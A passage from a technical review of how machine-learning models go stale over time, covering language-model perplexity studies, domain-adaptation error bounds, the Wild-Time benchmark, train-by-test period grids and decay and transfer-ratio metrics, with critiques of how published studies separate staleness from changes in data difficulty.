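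Retraining also could have helped only a little, because more than 90% of the stops were of Black or Hispanic people and the general model had already trained mostly on those stops. Every model trained on data from 2009 and 2010, so any harm from using old data would have lowered all the scores without showing up in the comparison.

### The same design for language models

A language model reads a text and predicts each word from the words before it. The standard score is perplexity. If the text has N words and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it, then

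perplexity = exp( −(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_N) / N )

Lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two models of the same design. They trained the stale model on all documents up to September 2017. For the control model, they started with documents from the end of 2019 and worked backwards until the training set was the same size, leaving out the test documents. They then measured how well each model predicted the same 24,000 documents, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019.

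| Documents | Share of the control's training data from 2018–2019 | Control's perplexity | Stale model's perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (a larger collection) | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

On the larger news collection, the control gave the correct next word a typical probability of about 5.4% (1 divided by 18.38), and the stale model about 4.7%. The size of the effect partly depends on how much recent text the control was trained on. Recent text made up a sixteenth of the training data for the WMT news, so the 6.3% increase there would probably have been larger if the control had been trained mainly on recent news.

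The control also allows a fair comparison between months. Lazaridou and colleagues divided the stale model's perplexity for each month by the control's. They warn against tracking the stale model's perplexity alone, because some months have longer documents, which raise perplexity for any model. The ratio rose from January 2018 to December 2019 in all three collections.

They found the same pattern for earlier test years and in German, where the stale model's perplexity was 30.87 and the control's 26.79. In a further experiment they kept the test documents from 2018 and 2019 and trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, moving the end of the training period back six months at a time. Perplexity rose steadily with the age of the training data. (A full grid of results would vary the test period as well.)

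A model with 60% more parameters (the numbers a model learns) had 5.5% lower perplexity, but it went out of date just as fast. By late 2019, the smaller control outperformed it.

Training on older data didn't hurt performance on every task. Lazaridou and colleagues tested models on questions about news articles from 2009, with the article supplied alongside each question. A model trained on data up to the end of 2008 and one trained on data up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models could copy the answer from the article, so they didn't need to know the year's news.

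The design probably overstates how much worse a stale model would do than one retrained every month, because the control is trained on news published after some of the articles it predicts. When it predicts an article from January 2018, for example, it has already been trained on news from December 2019, which would not have been available at the time.

In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) compared two models without hindsight. They trained one on news summaries from January 2012 and never updated it, and trained the other further on each new month's data. On later months, the stale model's perplexity was about 30% higher than the updated model's. This is a fair measure of the gain from monthly updates, but part of that gain may come from the updated model having seen more data, which can help even when the data is old. Separating the effects of newer data and more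 data would require giving the stale model the same amount of extra training on text from before 2012.

### What mixed training can get wrong

A model trained on mixed data can score too low because it has to fit two sets of data at once. Koh and colleagues had this problem when predicting where a protein called JUND attaches to DNA, which differs between cell types. Models trained and tested on a mixture of cell types had an average precision of 54.1, while models trained and tested on one cell type reached 62.4. The score on unfamiliar cell types was 42.9, about 11 points below the mixed models and about 20 below the single-type models. Either the network was too small to learn all the cell types together, or its inputs lacked the information to tell them apart. Koh and colleagues left the dataset out of WILDS, partly for this reason.

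New data may also be scarce. For the tumour images, Koh and colleagues had only ten slides from the new hospital and could use just one for training. That slide made up less than 2% of the training images, yet it raised accuracy on the other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%. This is still about 10 points below the 93.2% at the original hospitals, more likely because one slide wasn't enough than because the new hospital's slides are harder. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain tissue, and earlier work on a version of the same data closed the gap by varying the colours of the training images.

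The opposite error occurs when the new training data are too similar to the test data. The cell dataset has two images of each well, a small compartment of cells that all received the same treatment. For mixed training, Koh and colleagues moved one image of each well into the training set and tested on the other. Some of the mixed model's 9.9-point advantage may therefore have come from recognising particular wells. The wheat data may have a similar problem, because the training and test halves come from the same fields, cameras and days.

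News has a similar problem because several outlets often print nearly the same story. Lazaridou and colleagues removed near-copies with MinHash, a method for finding documents that share much of their text. But MinHash can miss two reports of the same event written in different words, so the control model may have been trained on one and tested on the other. Training on reports of recent events is partly what makes a model up to date, but it would be leakage if the aim was to measure how well the model predicts text about *new* events.

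Splitting by source rather than by item reduces the risk. The land-use dataset keeps its training and test locations apart, so a model can't do well on a later image just by remembering the same building. The equivalent for the yearbooks would be to keep all the portraits from one school's yearbook on the same side of the split.

Conflicting data and too few new examples therefore make a study understate staleness, while near-copies make it overstate it. Both problems may have affected the wheat study. Only about a quarter of its new training set came from overseas, but those photographs closely resembled the test set.

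### The joint error in learning theory

The idea that a single model might not fit both sets of data has a precise form in learning theory. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study a classifier that learns from one distribution, the source S, and has to work on another, the target T. Here these are the earlier and later periods. For every classifier h in a chosen family H,

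ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

ε_T(h) is the classifier's error rate on the target, which is 1 − A(s,t) for a model trained on the earlier period. ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source, or 1 − A(s,s).

The term d(S,T) measures how much the source and target inputs differ, based on how often classifiers in H disagree with each other on them. Each pair of classifiers has one disagreement rate on source inputs and another on target inputs. The largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs in H, is ½ d(S,T). Estimating it requires no labels.

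The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the smallest sum of source and target error, so that ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ. If h is wrong about a target example, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their disagreement rate on the target. That rate is at most ½ d(S,T) higher than their disagreement rate on the source. When they disagree on a source example, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

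In practice d(S,T) has to come from samples. With m unlabelled examples from each distribution, the bound for two-class problems gains an extra term,

4 √( (2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

and then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. The extra term shrinks as the samples grow.

Subtracting ε_S(h) from both sides of the bound shows that the ID-OOD gap is at most ½ d(S,T) + λ. But λ can be large for two reasons. If the later labels are partly random, every classifier makes errors on them, and training on later data can't remove those errors. If each period is easy by itself but the two require different answers for the same inputs, any single classifier must fail on one of them, though a model trained only on later data would do well on that data. We therefore can't tell from a large λ whether the later data are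 hard or just incompatible with the earlier data.

Mixed training gives a rough estimate of λ, and the argument above also works for more than two classes. The mixed model for land use was wrong on 41.0% of the early images and 42.6% of the later ones, so λ is at most about 83.6%. Adding this to the original model's 40.3% error on early images gives more than 100%, so with this estimate the bound does not exclude any error rate. The bound is more useful as a guide to what could go wrong than for calculation.

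On the early images, the original model was 59.7% accurate and the mixed model 59.0%, so adding later images to the training data lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. A serious conflict between the periods is therefore unlikely, and the mixed model is probably a fair reference. For JUND, the large difference between the mixed and single-type models suggested that the mixed model would be a poor reference.

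The theory also covers how heavily to weight each set of data. In earlier work, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues describe a trade-off between a large source set that is somewhat inaccurate for the target and a small target set that is accurate. Ben-David and colleagues derive a bound for training on a weighted combination of the two that is always at least as tight as the bounds for using the target data alone or weighting both errors equally. A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a better model, but a study that tries only one mixture may have picked a poor one. Trying several weights and choosing between them on later examples kept out of both training and testing would give a better estimate of the attainable accuracy.

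## The Wild-Time benchmark: six tasks split by date

Yao and colleagues built Wild-Time to compare 13 ways of training a model on data that change over time. None of the other 12 consistently beat standard training, which minimises the average error on the training examples and ignores their dates. Every method is tested on the same later data, so this comparison is valid even if those data are harder. But interpreting the drop from ID to OOD accuracy requires knowing whether they are harder, so Yao and colleagues also retrained their models on data from all periods, a version of the mixed training that Koh and colleagues recommend.

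The benchmark has five datasets and six tasks, because one set of hospital records serves for two.

| Task | Input | Prediction | Training period | Later period | Held out from training period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Portrait | Male or female | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 10% |
| FMoW-Time | Satellite image | One of 62 land uses | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 23% |
| MIMIC-Readmission | Diagnosis and treatment codes | Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 20% |
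| MIMIC-Mortality | Diagnosis and treatment codes | Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 20% |
| HuffPost | News headline | One of 11 news categories | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 10% |
| arXiv | Title of a research paper | One of 172 subject categories | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 10% |

FMoW-Time uses the satellite images from the land-use task in WILDS. The paper's main text gives 2015 as the end of the training period, but the image counts in the appendix place the split at the start of 2013. The held-out share is larger than usual because the images keep their WILDS grouping. The two MIMIC tasks use records of admissions to a Boston hospital. To protect patients, the records give only a three-year range for each admission, so the later period has only two blocks, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019.

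In a second evaluation, which is closer to routine retraining, Yao and colleagues train the model on one period after another and, after each one, test it on the next few. Every test period comes after the training data, so these scores don't supply A(t,t) either.

### The size of the drop

The scores below are for standard training, averaged over three random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. They are accuracies in per cent, except for hospital deaths, where the score is the AUC multiplied by 100.

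| Task | ID score | OOD score | ID-OOD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 (1.40) | 79.50 (6.23) | 18.49 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07 (0.15) | 54.07 (0.25) | 4.00 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 73.00 (2.94) | 61.33 (3.45) | 11.67 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 90.89 (0.59) | 72.89 (8.96) | 18.00 |
| HuffPost | 79.40 (0.05) | 70.42 (1.15) | 8.98 |
| arXiv | 53.78 (0.16) | 45.94 (0.97) | 7.84 |

The six gaps average 11.5 points, but Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% in their abstract, under both ways of evaluating, and don't show the calculation. Dividing each gap by its ID score gives an average relative drop of 14.6%, still below 20%. Using the score from the worst later period instead of the average later score gives an average drop of 17.7 points, or 22.3% in relative terms. The 20% may also average over the other training methods.

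The 20% figure may be out of date. Yao and colleagues gave the same figure in an earlier abstract, when the benchmark had seven datasets, and removing two datasets would normally change an average at least a little. The abstract of their workshop version, which also had seven datasets but only nine training methods, gives 21%. For standard training on the six final tasks, the figure to use is 11.5 points.

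### Training on all periods

To check whether the later examples are harder, Yao and colleagues trained standard models on merged training data from all periods and tested them on the original later examples. They compared these scores with those of models trained only on the earlier period. They report large differences on all the tasks and conclude that difficulty did not cause the gaps.

A large difference between those two scores is good evidence of staleness, but seeing how much difficulty contributed requires comparing the mixed score with the ID score, which Yao and colleagues don't do. The table below includes that comparison, using the mixed score as a stand-in for A(t,t). The scores come from their paper, which doesn't include the subtractions in the last two columns.

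| Task | ID score | Mixed training, later period | OOD score | Difficulty change | Staleness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 | 94.57 | 79.50 | 3.4 | 15.1 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07 | 57.80 | 54.07 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 90.89 | 91.00 | 72.89 | −0.1 | 18.1 |
| HuffPost | 79.40 | 78.11 | 70.42 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| arXiv | 53.78 | 52.12 | 45.94 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 73.00 | 57.18 | 61.33 | 15.8 | −4.2 |

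In the first five tasks, staleness accounts for about four-fifths or more of the gap, and the change in difficulty is at most 3.4 points, so Yao and colleagues seem mostly right about these tasks. For hospital deaths, mixed training recovers the entire loss.

The FMoW-Time result differs somewhat from the WILDS result on the same collection of images, where harder images accounted for 2.3 points of the 6.7-point gap. The later period starts in 2016 in WILDS but in 2013 in Wild-Time, which gives each of its five years equal weight. The hard images from 2017 therefore count for less in Wild-Time.

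An average over years can also hide a difficult year. Even the yearbook network with mixed training scored only 78.57% in its worst later year, 16 points below its average. A single year has only a few hundred portraits, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a shortfall that large. The network trained only on earlier portraits scored 63.09% in its worst year. Yao and colleagues note that its accuracy fluctuated a lot and was higher in 1991–1996 than in 1981–1986. If the network had simply become more out of date each year, its accuracy would have been lower in the later period. Iovine and colleagues later examined the years separately.

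For the paper titles, much of the staleness loss can be avoided without any later data. Fine-tuning, which here means training on one year at a time from oldest to most recent, reached 50.31% on the later titles, recovering 4.4 of the 6.2 points. Yao and colleagues explain that this favours the last few periods. Recent titles are presumably a better guide to the next few years because subjects move between fields. For instance, the phrase "neural network attack" used to appear mostly in computer security and later became more common in machine learning.

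Yao and colleagues also graph accuracy in each later period, with a line labelled "Oracle ID" as an upper bound. The line shows the best *ID* score that any method achieved, although its name suggests a reference model. Using it as the upper bound for later years assumes that attainable accuracy stayed the same, the assumption that the mixed training was supposed to test.

### The readmission exception

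On the readmission task, models trained on both earlier and later patients were right for 57.18% of the later patients, while models trained only on earlier patients were right for 61.33%. Adding data from the test period therefore lowered accuracy by about four points. Yao and colleagues count this task among the successes of their check, even though the gap is in the wrong direction.

Taken at face value, the split would mean, strangely, that later patients were almost 16 points harder to predict and that a model did better when it wasn't trained on any of them.

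Chance is one possible reason. The standard deviation for standard training is 3.45 points across three runs, so its average is uncertain by about 2.0 points (3.45 divided by the square root of 3). Yao and colleagues give no standard deviation for the mixed models. If their scores varied as much, the difference between the two averages would be uncertain by about 2.8 points, and a difference of 4.2 points in the wrong direction would not be very surprising. But chance on this scale can't explain why the mixed score is 15.8 points below the ID score.

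Perhaps the share of patients who were readmitted changed. Yao and colleagues report that label frequencies change over time in every one of their datasets. In the extreme case where the codes contained no information about readmission, a model could do no better than always give the more common answer. If that answer was right for 73% of earlier patients but only 57% of later ones, accuracy would fall by 16 points and retraining would not help. A change like this could make the later patients harder to predict, but it doesn't explain why training on some of them lowers the score, since that should teach a model the new frequencies.

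A single network may also have had trouble fitting both periods, as happened with the JUND protein in WILDS. For example, the same diagnosis might lead to a quick return to hospital under one discharge policy and not under another. If so, the mixed model should also do worse on the earlier patients, but Yao and colleagues don't report its score on them. A general problem with the codes is unlikely, because mixed training worked very well for predicting deaths from the same admissions and codes with the same kind of network.

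The strongest evidence that the mixed model is a bad reference comes from the other training methods. Elastic weight consolidation trains on one period after another, and tries to preserve what the network learned before by limiting changes to the parameters that mattered most. Using only patients from before 2014, it got 66.40% of the later patients right. If a network could reach 66.40% with no later data at all, then 57.18% was clearly not the most that anyone could attain. With 66.40% as the reference, the gap splits into 6.6 points of difficulty and 5.1 of staleness. (This was the best of 11 methods, and the best of several noisy scores is usually a bit too high.)

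So the readmission result looks more like a failure to train a good reference than a case of much harder data. This would have been easier to judge if Yao and colleagues had reported the AUC for readmission, as they did for deaths, because a model that gives every patient the same answer has an AUC of 50 on their scale, whatever share of patients return.

### Doubts about the check

The yearbook figures are inconsistent. Standard training scores 81.98% on later portraits in the table for the mixed-training check but 79.50% in the main results, and its worst-year score is 69.62% in the first and 63.09% in the second. Both of the check's figures match those for fine-tuning in the main results, while its figures for the other five tasks match standard training, so most likely somebody copied the wrong row. With 81.98% as the OOD score, the staleness loss would be 12.6 points instead of 15.1,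 and the difficulty change would still be 3.4.

A more important uncertainty is whether the mixed models were tested on examples they had been trained on. In the standard design, the later test set contains every later example, because none are needed for training. Yao and colleagues write that they merged training data from all periods and evaluated on "the original OOD examples". If they trained on the usual 90% of each later period and left the test set unchanged, 90% of the test examples were also training examples. They may equally well have removed those examples from the test set without mentioning it. The instructions they published with their code include settings for the split date and year-by-year testing, but don't explain how to build the mixed data, so the overlap is possible but not established.

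If the model did train on some of the test examples, the mixed score is too high by q × m points, where q is the share of test examples it trained on and m is the number of points by which it is more accurate on examples it has seen than on similar ones it hasn't. With q = 0.9 and m = 3, the score is 2.7 points too high. Correcting for this would raise the difficulty change for the yearbooks from 3.4 to 6.1 points and lower the staleness loss by 2.7 points.

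The short training runs limit m to some extent. The model for paper titles trained for 6,000 steps of 64 titles each, or 384,000 titles, while the merged training data hold about 1.85 million. If the mixed model trained for the usual number of steps, it was trained on only about a fifth of them, so overlap probably didn't matter much there. The yearbook network and the headline model would each have gone through their merged data about three times, which is enough for some memorising. But the headline model's mixed score, 78.11%, is slightly below its 79.40% on unseen earlier headlines, and it would probably have been higher if the model had memorised most of the test.

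The training runs were also too short for any of these scores to reflect the best a model could do. The standard model for paper titles processed fewer than two-fifths of its million training titles. Longer training could raise both the ID score and the mixed score, possibly by different amounts.

The yearbooks may have a smaller overlap even in the standard design. The published counts of training, held-out and later portraits add up to 828 more than the 37,189 portraits in the dataset, and the earlier period includes 828 portraits from 1970, so that year may be on both sides of the split. It would be only one of 44 later years, so it can't have changed the average much.

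The hospital tasks have a different problem with near-copies. Yao and colleagues treat each admission as a separate example, and the same patient can have several. Someone readmitted within 15 days has at least two admissions close together, probably with many of the same codes. Yao and colleagues don't mention keeping a patient's admissions on the same side of a split. If a random split puts one in the training set and another in the test set, the model can do well partly by recognising the patient. This could also help it predict deaths, because a patient who appears again must have survived the earlier stay. Recognising patients would raise both the ID score and the mixed score. It would raise the OOD score less, because fewer patients have admissions on both sides of the date split. Some of the 18.1 points of staleness on the mortality task may come from this.

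### Datasets chosen because accuracy dropped

Yao and colleagues included a dataset only if the data came from a real setting and carried dates, models lost substantial accuracy between the training and test periods, and the change was gradual. These conditions are sensible for testing remedies, which need a drop in accuracy to fix, but they mean that Wild-Time can't show how common such drops are. The Yelp reviews in WILDS would not have qualified, because an old model was more accurate on reviews from later years than on those from its own.

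Yao and colleagues also chose the split dates based on the size of the drop. For each dataset, they tried dates that put between 40% and 80% of the data in the earlier part, trained standard models for each date, and kept the date with the largest gap between ID and OOD accuracy. A team deploying a model can't choose its date this way, so the gap at a typical date would be smaller.

Choosing the date with the largest measured gap also tends to overstate the true gap, because chance affects which date is chosen. Suppose the true gap is 5 points at each of five possible dates, and chance shifts each measured gap with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the five errors are independent, the largest measured gap will be about 8.5 points on average. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real effect is probably weaker. Running new seeds after choosing the date would reduce it further,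 but Yao and colleagues don't mention doing so. Chance could have inflated the apparent difficulty change through an unusually high ID score, or the apparent staleness loss through an unusually low OOD score.

Some other choices in Wild-Time probably made the gaps smaller. It keeps only the 11 of HuffPost's 41 original categories that appear in every year, so the model is never tested on a new category. It also sorts research papers by the date of an update, so an old paper revised in 2018 can count as a 2018 paper. This makes the two periods more alike than their dates suggest.

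Yao and colleagues also discuss two datasets, Drug-BA and Precipitation, that they left out of the benchmark because the data didn't meet the conditions. In Drug-BA, a model trained on data from 2013 to 2016 predicts how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target molecules in data from 2017 to 2020. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured strength. They compared standard and mixed training on Drug-BA too. They list both datasets under data without gradual shifts, so their absence isn't evidence that models held up well on them.

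Leaving them out narrows what the benchmark can represent. By design, it excludes abrupt changes, like the one that set off the sepsis alarm in April 2020, and tasks on which old models keep working. Restoring the two datasets would add some variety, but they were also candidates for a benchmark about temporal shift, not a random sample of prediction tasks. To estimate how often models lose accuracy over time, researchers would have to choose both the tasks and the split dates before seeing any scores.

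## Testing every training period on every test period

A grid gives every period its own reference score, whereas mixed training gives one score for the whole later period. To build the grid, the researcher divides the data into periods, trains a model on each, and tests every model on held-out examples from every period. Rows are training periods and columns are test periods, so the cell in row s and column t is A(s,t). Here is an invented grid for three periods, in per cent.

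| Trained on | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90 | 82 | 74 |
| Period 2 | 88 | 84 | 76 |
| Period 3 | 86 | 83 | 78 |

The diagonal (90, 84 and 78) shows each model's accuracy on the period it was trained on. In the first row, the model trained on period 1 falls from 90 on its own period to 74 on period 3, an ID-OOD gap of 16 points. The model trained on period 3 reaches only 78 on that same period. So 4 of the 16 points come from training on period 1 instead of period 3, and the other 12 come from period 3 being harder.

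Every score in a column comes from the same test examples, so difficulty is fixed and the differences come from training. Along a row, the test examples change at every step, so difficulty and staleness change together. (Columns aren't perfect either. If one period has few training examples or bad labels, its model will do worse in every column.)

The cells below the diagonal, where models are tested on periods earlier than their own, provide a quick check for differences in difficulty. The period-3 model scores 78 on its own period and 86 on period 1. Distribution shift alone would lower accuracy on both earlier and later periods, so the higher score suggests that period 1 was easier.

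Even a partly filled grid can change the diagnosis. The models in *Long-Term Variability in Physiological-Arousal Relationships for Robust Emotion Estimation* (2025) estimate how emotionally aroused people are from bodily signals. Accuracy was 77.1% in the first period and 71.6% in the second, where a model trained on the second period reached 73.1%. The paper attributes the drop to temporal shift rather than harder data, but only 1.5 of the 5.5 points are staleness. (By AUC, staleness is about half of a smaller drop.)

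### Four language tasks

In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) built grids for four tasks in English. The models had to find names of people, places and organisations in tweets, restore capital letters in *New York Times* sentences, pick out negative Amazon reviews, and sort *New York Times* articles by section. The right answers to these tasks don't depend on the date, unlike the answer to "who runs this company?" Each task has six periods, each lasting one year for the tweets and three years for the rest.

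Most of the models had already learned about language from large amounts of unlabelled text (pretraining). Each model then learned the task from labelled examples from a single period. Agarwal and Nenkova used the same number of examples for every period, because training on all the data up to each period would have given later models more examples.

With only 2,000 tweets a year, they couldn't set aside a test set, so they tested each model only on later periods and left the diagonal empty. The best available reference for a test period is therefore the model trained on the period just before it. These are the results on tweets for RoBERTa, the newest of the four pretrained models. The score is F1, which combines the share of the names a model marks that are correct with the share of the real names it finds.

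| Trained on | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| 2015 | | 72.0 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| 2016 | | | 70.3 | 69.3 | 78.9 |
| 2017 | | | | 68.6 | 78.3 |
| 2018 | | | | | 80.0 |

The model trained on 2014 tweets scored 10 points higher on tweets from 2019 than on those from 2015. Every model did about 10 points better on tweets from 2019 than on those from 2018, so the 2019 tweets were easier. The model trained on 2018 tweets still beat the 2014 model on them by 2.2 points. It isn't clear why the 2019 tweets were easier. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and Agarwal and Nenkova note that tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names, but that doesn't explain a jump a year later.

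The same comparison works for all four tasks. The table below includes the oldest model's score on the period right after its training period and the newest model's score on the last period. Both models are one period old when tested, so the difference between these scores roughly measures the change in difficulty. The last two columns are differences between published RoBERTa scores.

| Task | Oldest model, first later period | Oldest model, last period | Newest model, last period | Difficulty change | Staleness loss |
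|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | −12.5 | 2.2 |
| Capital letters | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Negative reviews | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | −9.0 | 5.0 |
| Article sections | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 | −2.4 | 8.4 |

On tweets and reviews, the oldest model's score rose even as the model went out of date. On articles, it lost 8.4 points to staleness, but its score fell by only 6.0 because the last articles were slightly easier. Harder text caused most of the drop only for capital letters. The true staleness losses are probably a little larger, since the newest model is itself one period old.

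Agarwal and Nenkova found that newer training data improved RoBERTa on all four tasks by a statistically significant amount. The change in a fixed model's score over time was significant for only two, upwards for reviews and downwards for articles. (Their test assumes that its ten differences are independent. They share models and test periods, so the evidence is weaker than the test implies.)

Pretraining greatly reduced staleness. A network that started from random word representations lost 13.8 points to staleness on tweets and 20.6 on articles, by the same subtraction. This may be because it had to learn everything about language from one period's labelled examples.

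Newer data can also help without newer human labels. Agarwal and Nenkova had an old model label the newer tweets, then trained another model on those tweets and the old human-labelled ones. With RoBERTa, this raised the score by 1.8 points on average over the oldest model, compared with 1.4 for training only on newer tweets with human labels. However, the first approach used about twice as much training data, and training on both sets with human labels scored higher still.

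Agarwal and Nenkova's main advice is to test models from every training period on every test period. Many earlier studies tested only on the last period. That can show whether newer training data help in that period, but not how a model's accuracy changes over time, and the chosen period may be unusual. Agarwal and Nenkova could have been misled in this way when they continued pretraining their models on newer tweets, because the method looked good on 2019 alone. Averaged over all the test years, it raised BERT's score by 0.84 points and lowered RoBERTa's by the same amount.

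They also advise choosing a model's settings with data from the training period, because using data from the test year can exaggerate the benefit of retraining. Studies should also try several pretrained models, since results for one often don't hold for another.

### When pretraining covers the test period

Every cell of the tweet grid uses the same pretrained RoBERTa, whose pretraining text includes news from September 2016 to February 2019. The "2014 model" was therefore trained on 2014 labels after pretraining on text that included news from years later. If that later text helped, it would have raised accuracy across the whole 2019 column, making the 2019 tweets look easier and the 2014 model look less out of date. This effect can't be detected from the grid alone.

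Agarwal and Nenkova think the overlap matters little. They tested two older sets of word representations, GloVe and ELMo, whose pretraining text predates the tweets, and neither got significantly worse over time. Both did better on Amazon reviews from 2016 to 2018, which that text doesn't cover either, than on earlier reviews. The models that sorted articles got worse even when their pretraining text covered the test years.

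The results on tweets leave some doubt. Between 2015 and 2019, the oldest GloVe model lost 1.1 points and the oldest ELMo model gained 3.5. BERT, whose pretraining text may run to 2018, gained 7.0, and RoBERTa gained 10.3. The models with more recent pretraining text gained more, but they are also better in other ways. A smaller BERT with the same pretraining text gained only 1.5 points, so size alone makes a big difference. A RoBERTa of about that size gained 6.8, but it had much more pretraining text as well as more recent text.

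Separating these causes would require pretraining the same model several times on equal amounts of text with different end dates. Agarwal and Nenkova call for such experiments but say the experiments need a lot of time and computing. They recommend avoiding overlap where possible and always reporting the dates of the pretraining text.

### How an average decay score lets difficulty in

Holzinger and Colletti built much larger grids from yearbook portraits (104 periods), Amazon reviews (20) and research papers (26). Their training is cumulative, so the model in row s is trained on all data through period s. Many teams retrain this way, but it means that models in lower rows have more training data as well as newer data.

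They summarise each grid with a score called decay. If M(s,t) is the accuracy on period t of a model trained on everything up to s, then

decay = (mean of M(t,t) over all t) − (mean of M(s,t) over all s < t)

The formula takes the average of the diagonal and subtracts the average of all the cells where the test period comes after the training period. In the invented grid, the diagonal averages 84. The three future cells are 82, 74 and 76, which average 77.3, so the decay is 6.7 points.

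Those three cells are only 2, 4 and 2 points below the diagonal cells in their own columns, an average of 2.7. The other 4.0 points come from differences in difficulty between the test periods that the two averages cover. The diagonal average counts every period once, while the future average leaves out period 1, which is the easiest, and counts period 3 twice. With 104 yearbook years, the future average gives 2013 twice as much weight as the diagonal average does and leaves out 1905.

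Difficulty can also make the score too small. If the early periods are harder, they lower the diagonal average more than the future average. The 1905 models had accuracies between 40% and 70% on 1905 portraits, all multiples of 10%, which suggests a very small test set.

Holzinger and Colletti also plot average accuracy against the number of years since training. They write that this separates the effect of time from the difficulty of any single period, but it does so only partly, because the averages for longer delays include only later test periods. In the invented grid, their curve would fall by 10 points, from 84 with no delay to 79 after one period and 74 after two, while staleness after two periods is only 4 points.

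Subtracting within each column before averaging would fix both measures. This means averaging M(t,t) − M(s,t) over every future cell, which gives 2.7 for the invented grid. The published grids contain all the numbers needed for this calculation.

The overall decay score averages very different rows together, so the separate rows give a better idea of what happened in the yearbooks. A large convolutional network, which classifies an image by combining information from small patches, scored 97.1% on 1944 portraits after training up to that year, and averaged 80.2% on later years. The same kind of network trained up to 1978 scored 85.9% on 1978 and 91.4% on later years. In that row, 18 of the 21 models did better on later years than on 1978, so 1978 was probably a hard year.

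### Why the smallest gap can belong to a worse model

Ranking models by how little accuracy they lose is risky even when the data is equally hard for all of them. The table shows four of Holzinger and Colletti's yearbook models, with each own-period score calculated as the sum of the other two columns.

| Model | Own period (%) | Later years (%) | Decay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 |
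| Medium convolutional network | 92.3 | 78.4 | 13.9 |
| DINOv3-S, pretrained on other images | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 |
| Small multilayer perceptron | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 |

The multilayer perceptron, a simple network that treats the image as a list of pixel values, has the smallest decay of the 21 models. DINOv3-S has the second smallest decay and the lowest accuracy on later years. The large convolutional network has the third-largest decay but the highest accuracy on later years. Choosing the model with the smallest decay instead of the most accurate one on later years would raise the error rate on later portraits from 21% to nearly 38%.

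Weaker models can lose less accuracy over time because they start closer to the roughly 50% that guessing would get in any period. The small perceptron is 19.4 points more accurate than guessing in its training period and 12.3 points more accurate later, so it keeps about 63% of its advantage. The large convolutional network keeps about 68% of a much larger advantage.

Holzinger and Colletti advise teams to consider how long they will wait before retraining, as well as held-out accuracy. This is sensible for very long delays, because the convolutional networks lose their lead on the most distant years, although every model's accuracy is close to chance by then.

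The Amazon results are similar. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained model, had the smallest decay, but its average error on later reviews was 0.849, compared with 0.776 for a small transformer. On research papers, however, DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5 AUC points, while most models lost about 3.

### Dividing by the reference

Iovine and colleagues propose measures that use the diagonal as a reference in each column. Their basic quantity is the transfer ratio,

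g(s,t) = A(s,t) / A(t,t)

which is the share of attainable accuracy that the older model keeps. For the oldest model in the invented grid, it is 82/84, or 97.6%, in period 2 and 74/78, or 94.9%, in period 3.

The adaptation score combines the next n periods:

adaptation score = [A(s,s+1) + … + A(s,s+n)] / [A(s+1,s+1) + … + A(s+n,s+n)]

For the same model, this is (82 + 74)/(84 + 78), or 96.3%. Both averages cover the same test periods, so differences in difficulty between periods don't affect this ratio the way they affect decay.

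The stability horizon is the largest h for which g(s,s+h) is at least some threshold δ. With δ = 0.95, the oldest model's horizon is one period. Because the horizon is set by the last period that meets the threshold, a model that failed for five years and recovered in the sixth would have a horizon of six years, even though Iovine and colleagues describe the horizon as how long a model stays reliable.

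The drift horizon is supposed to show when the loss becomes statistically evident. It starts from S₀ = 0 and adds up changes in accuracy, ignoring those smaller than a tolerance ε:

S_h = max(0, S_(h−1) + |A(s,s+h) − A(s,s)| − ε)

The horizon is the first h at which S_h exceeds a limit λ. This formula uses raw accuracy and no reference, so it doesn't remove the effect of harder data. With ε = 1 point and λ = 15 points, the oldest model crosses the limit in period 3, where its sum reaches 7 + 15 = 22. A model with no staleness would score 84 and 78. Its sum would reach 5 + 11 = 16, so it would also cross in period 3. Because the formula ignores the sign of a change, it also counts a large improvement as drift.

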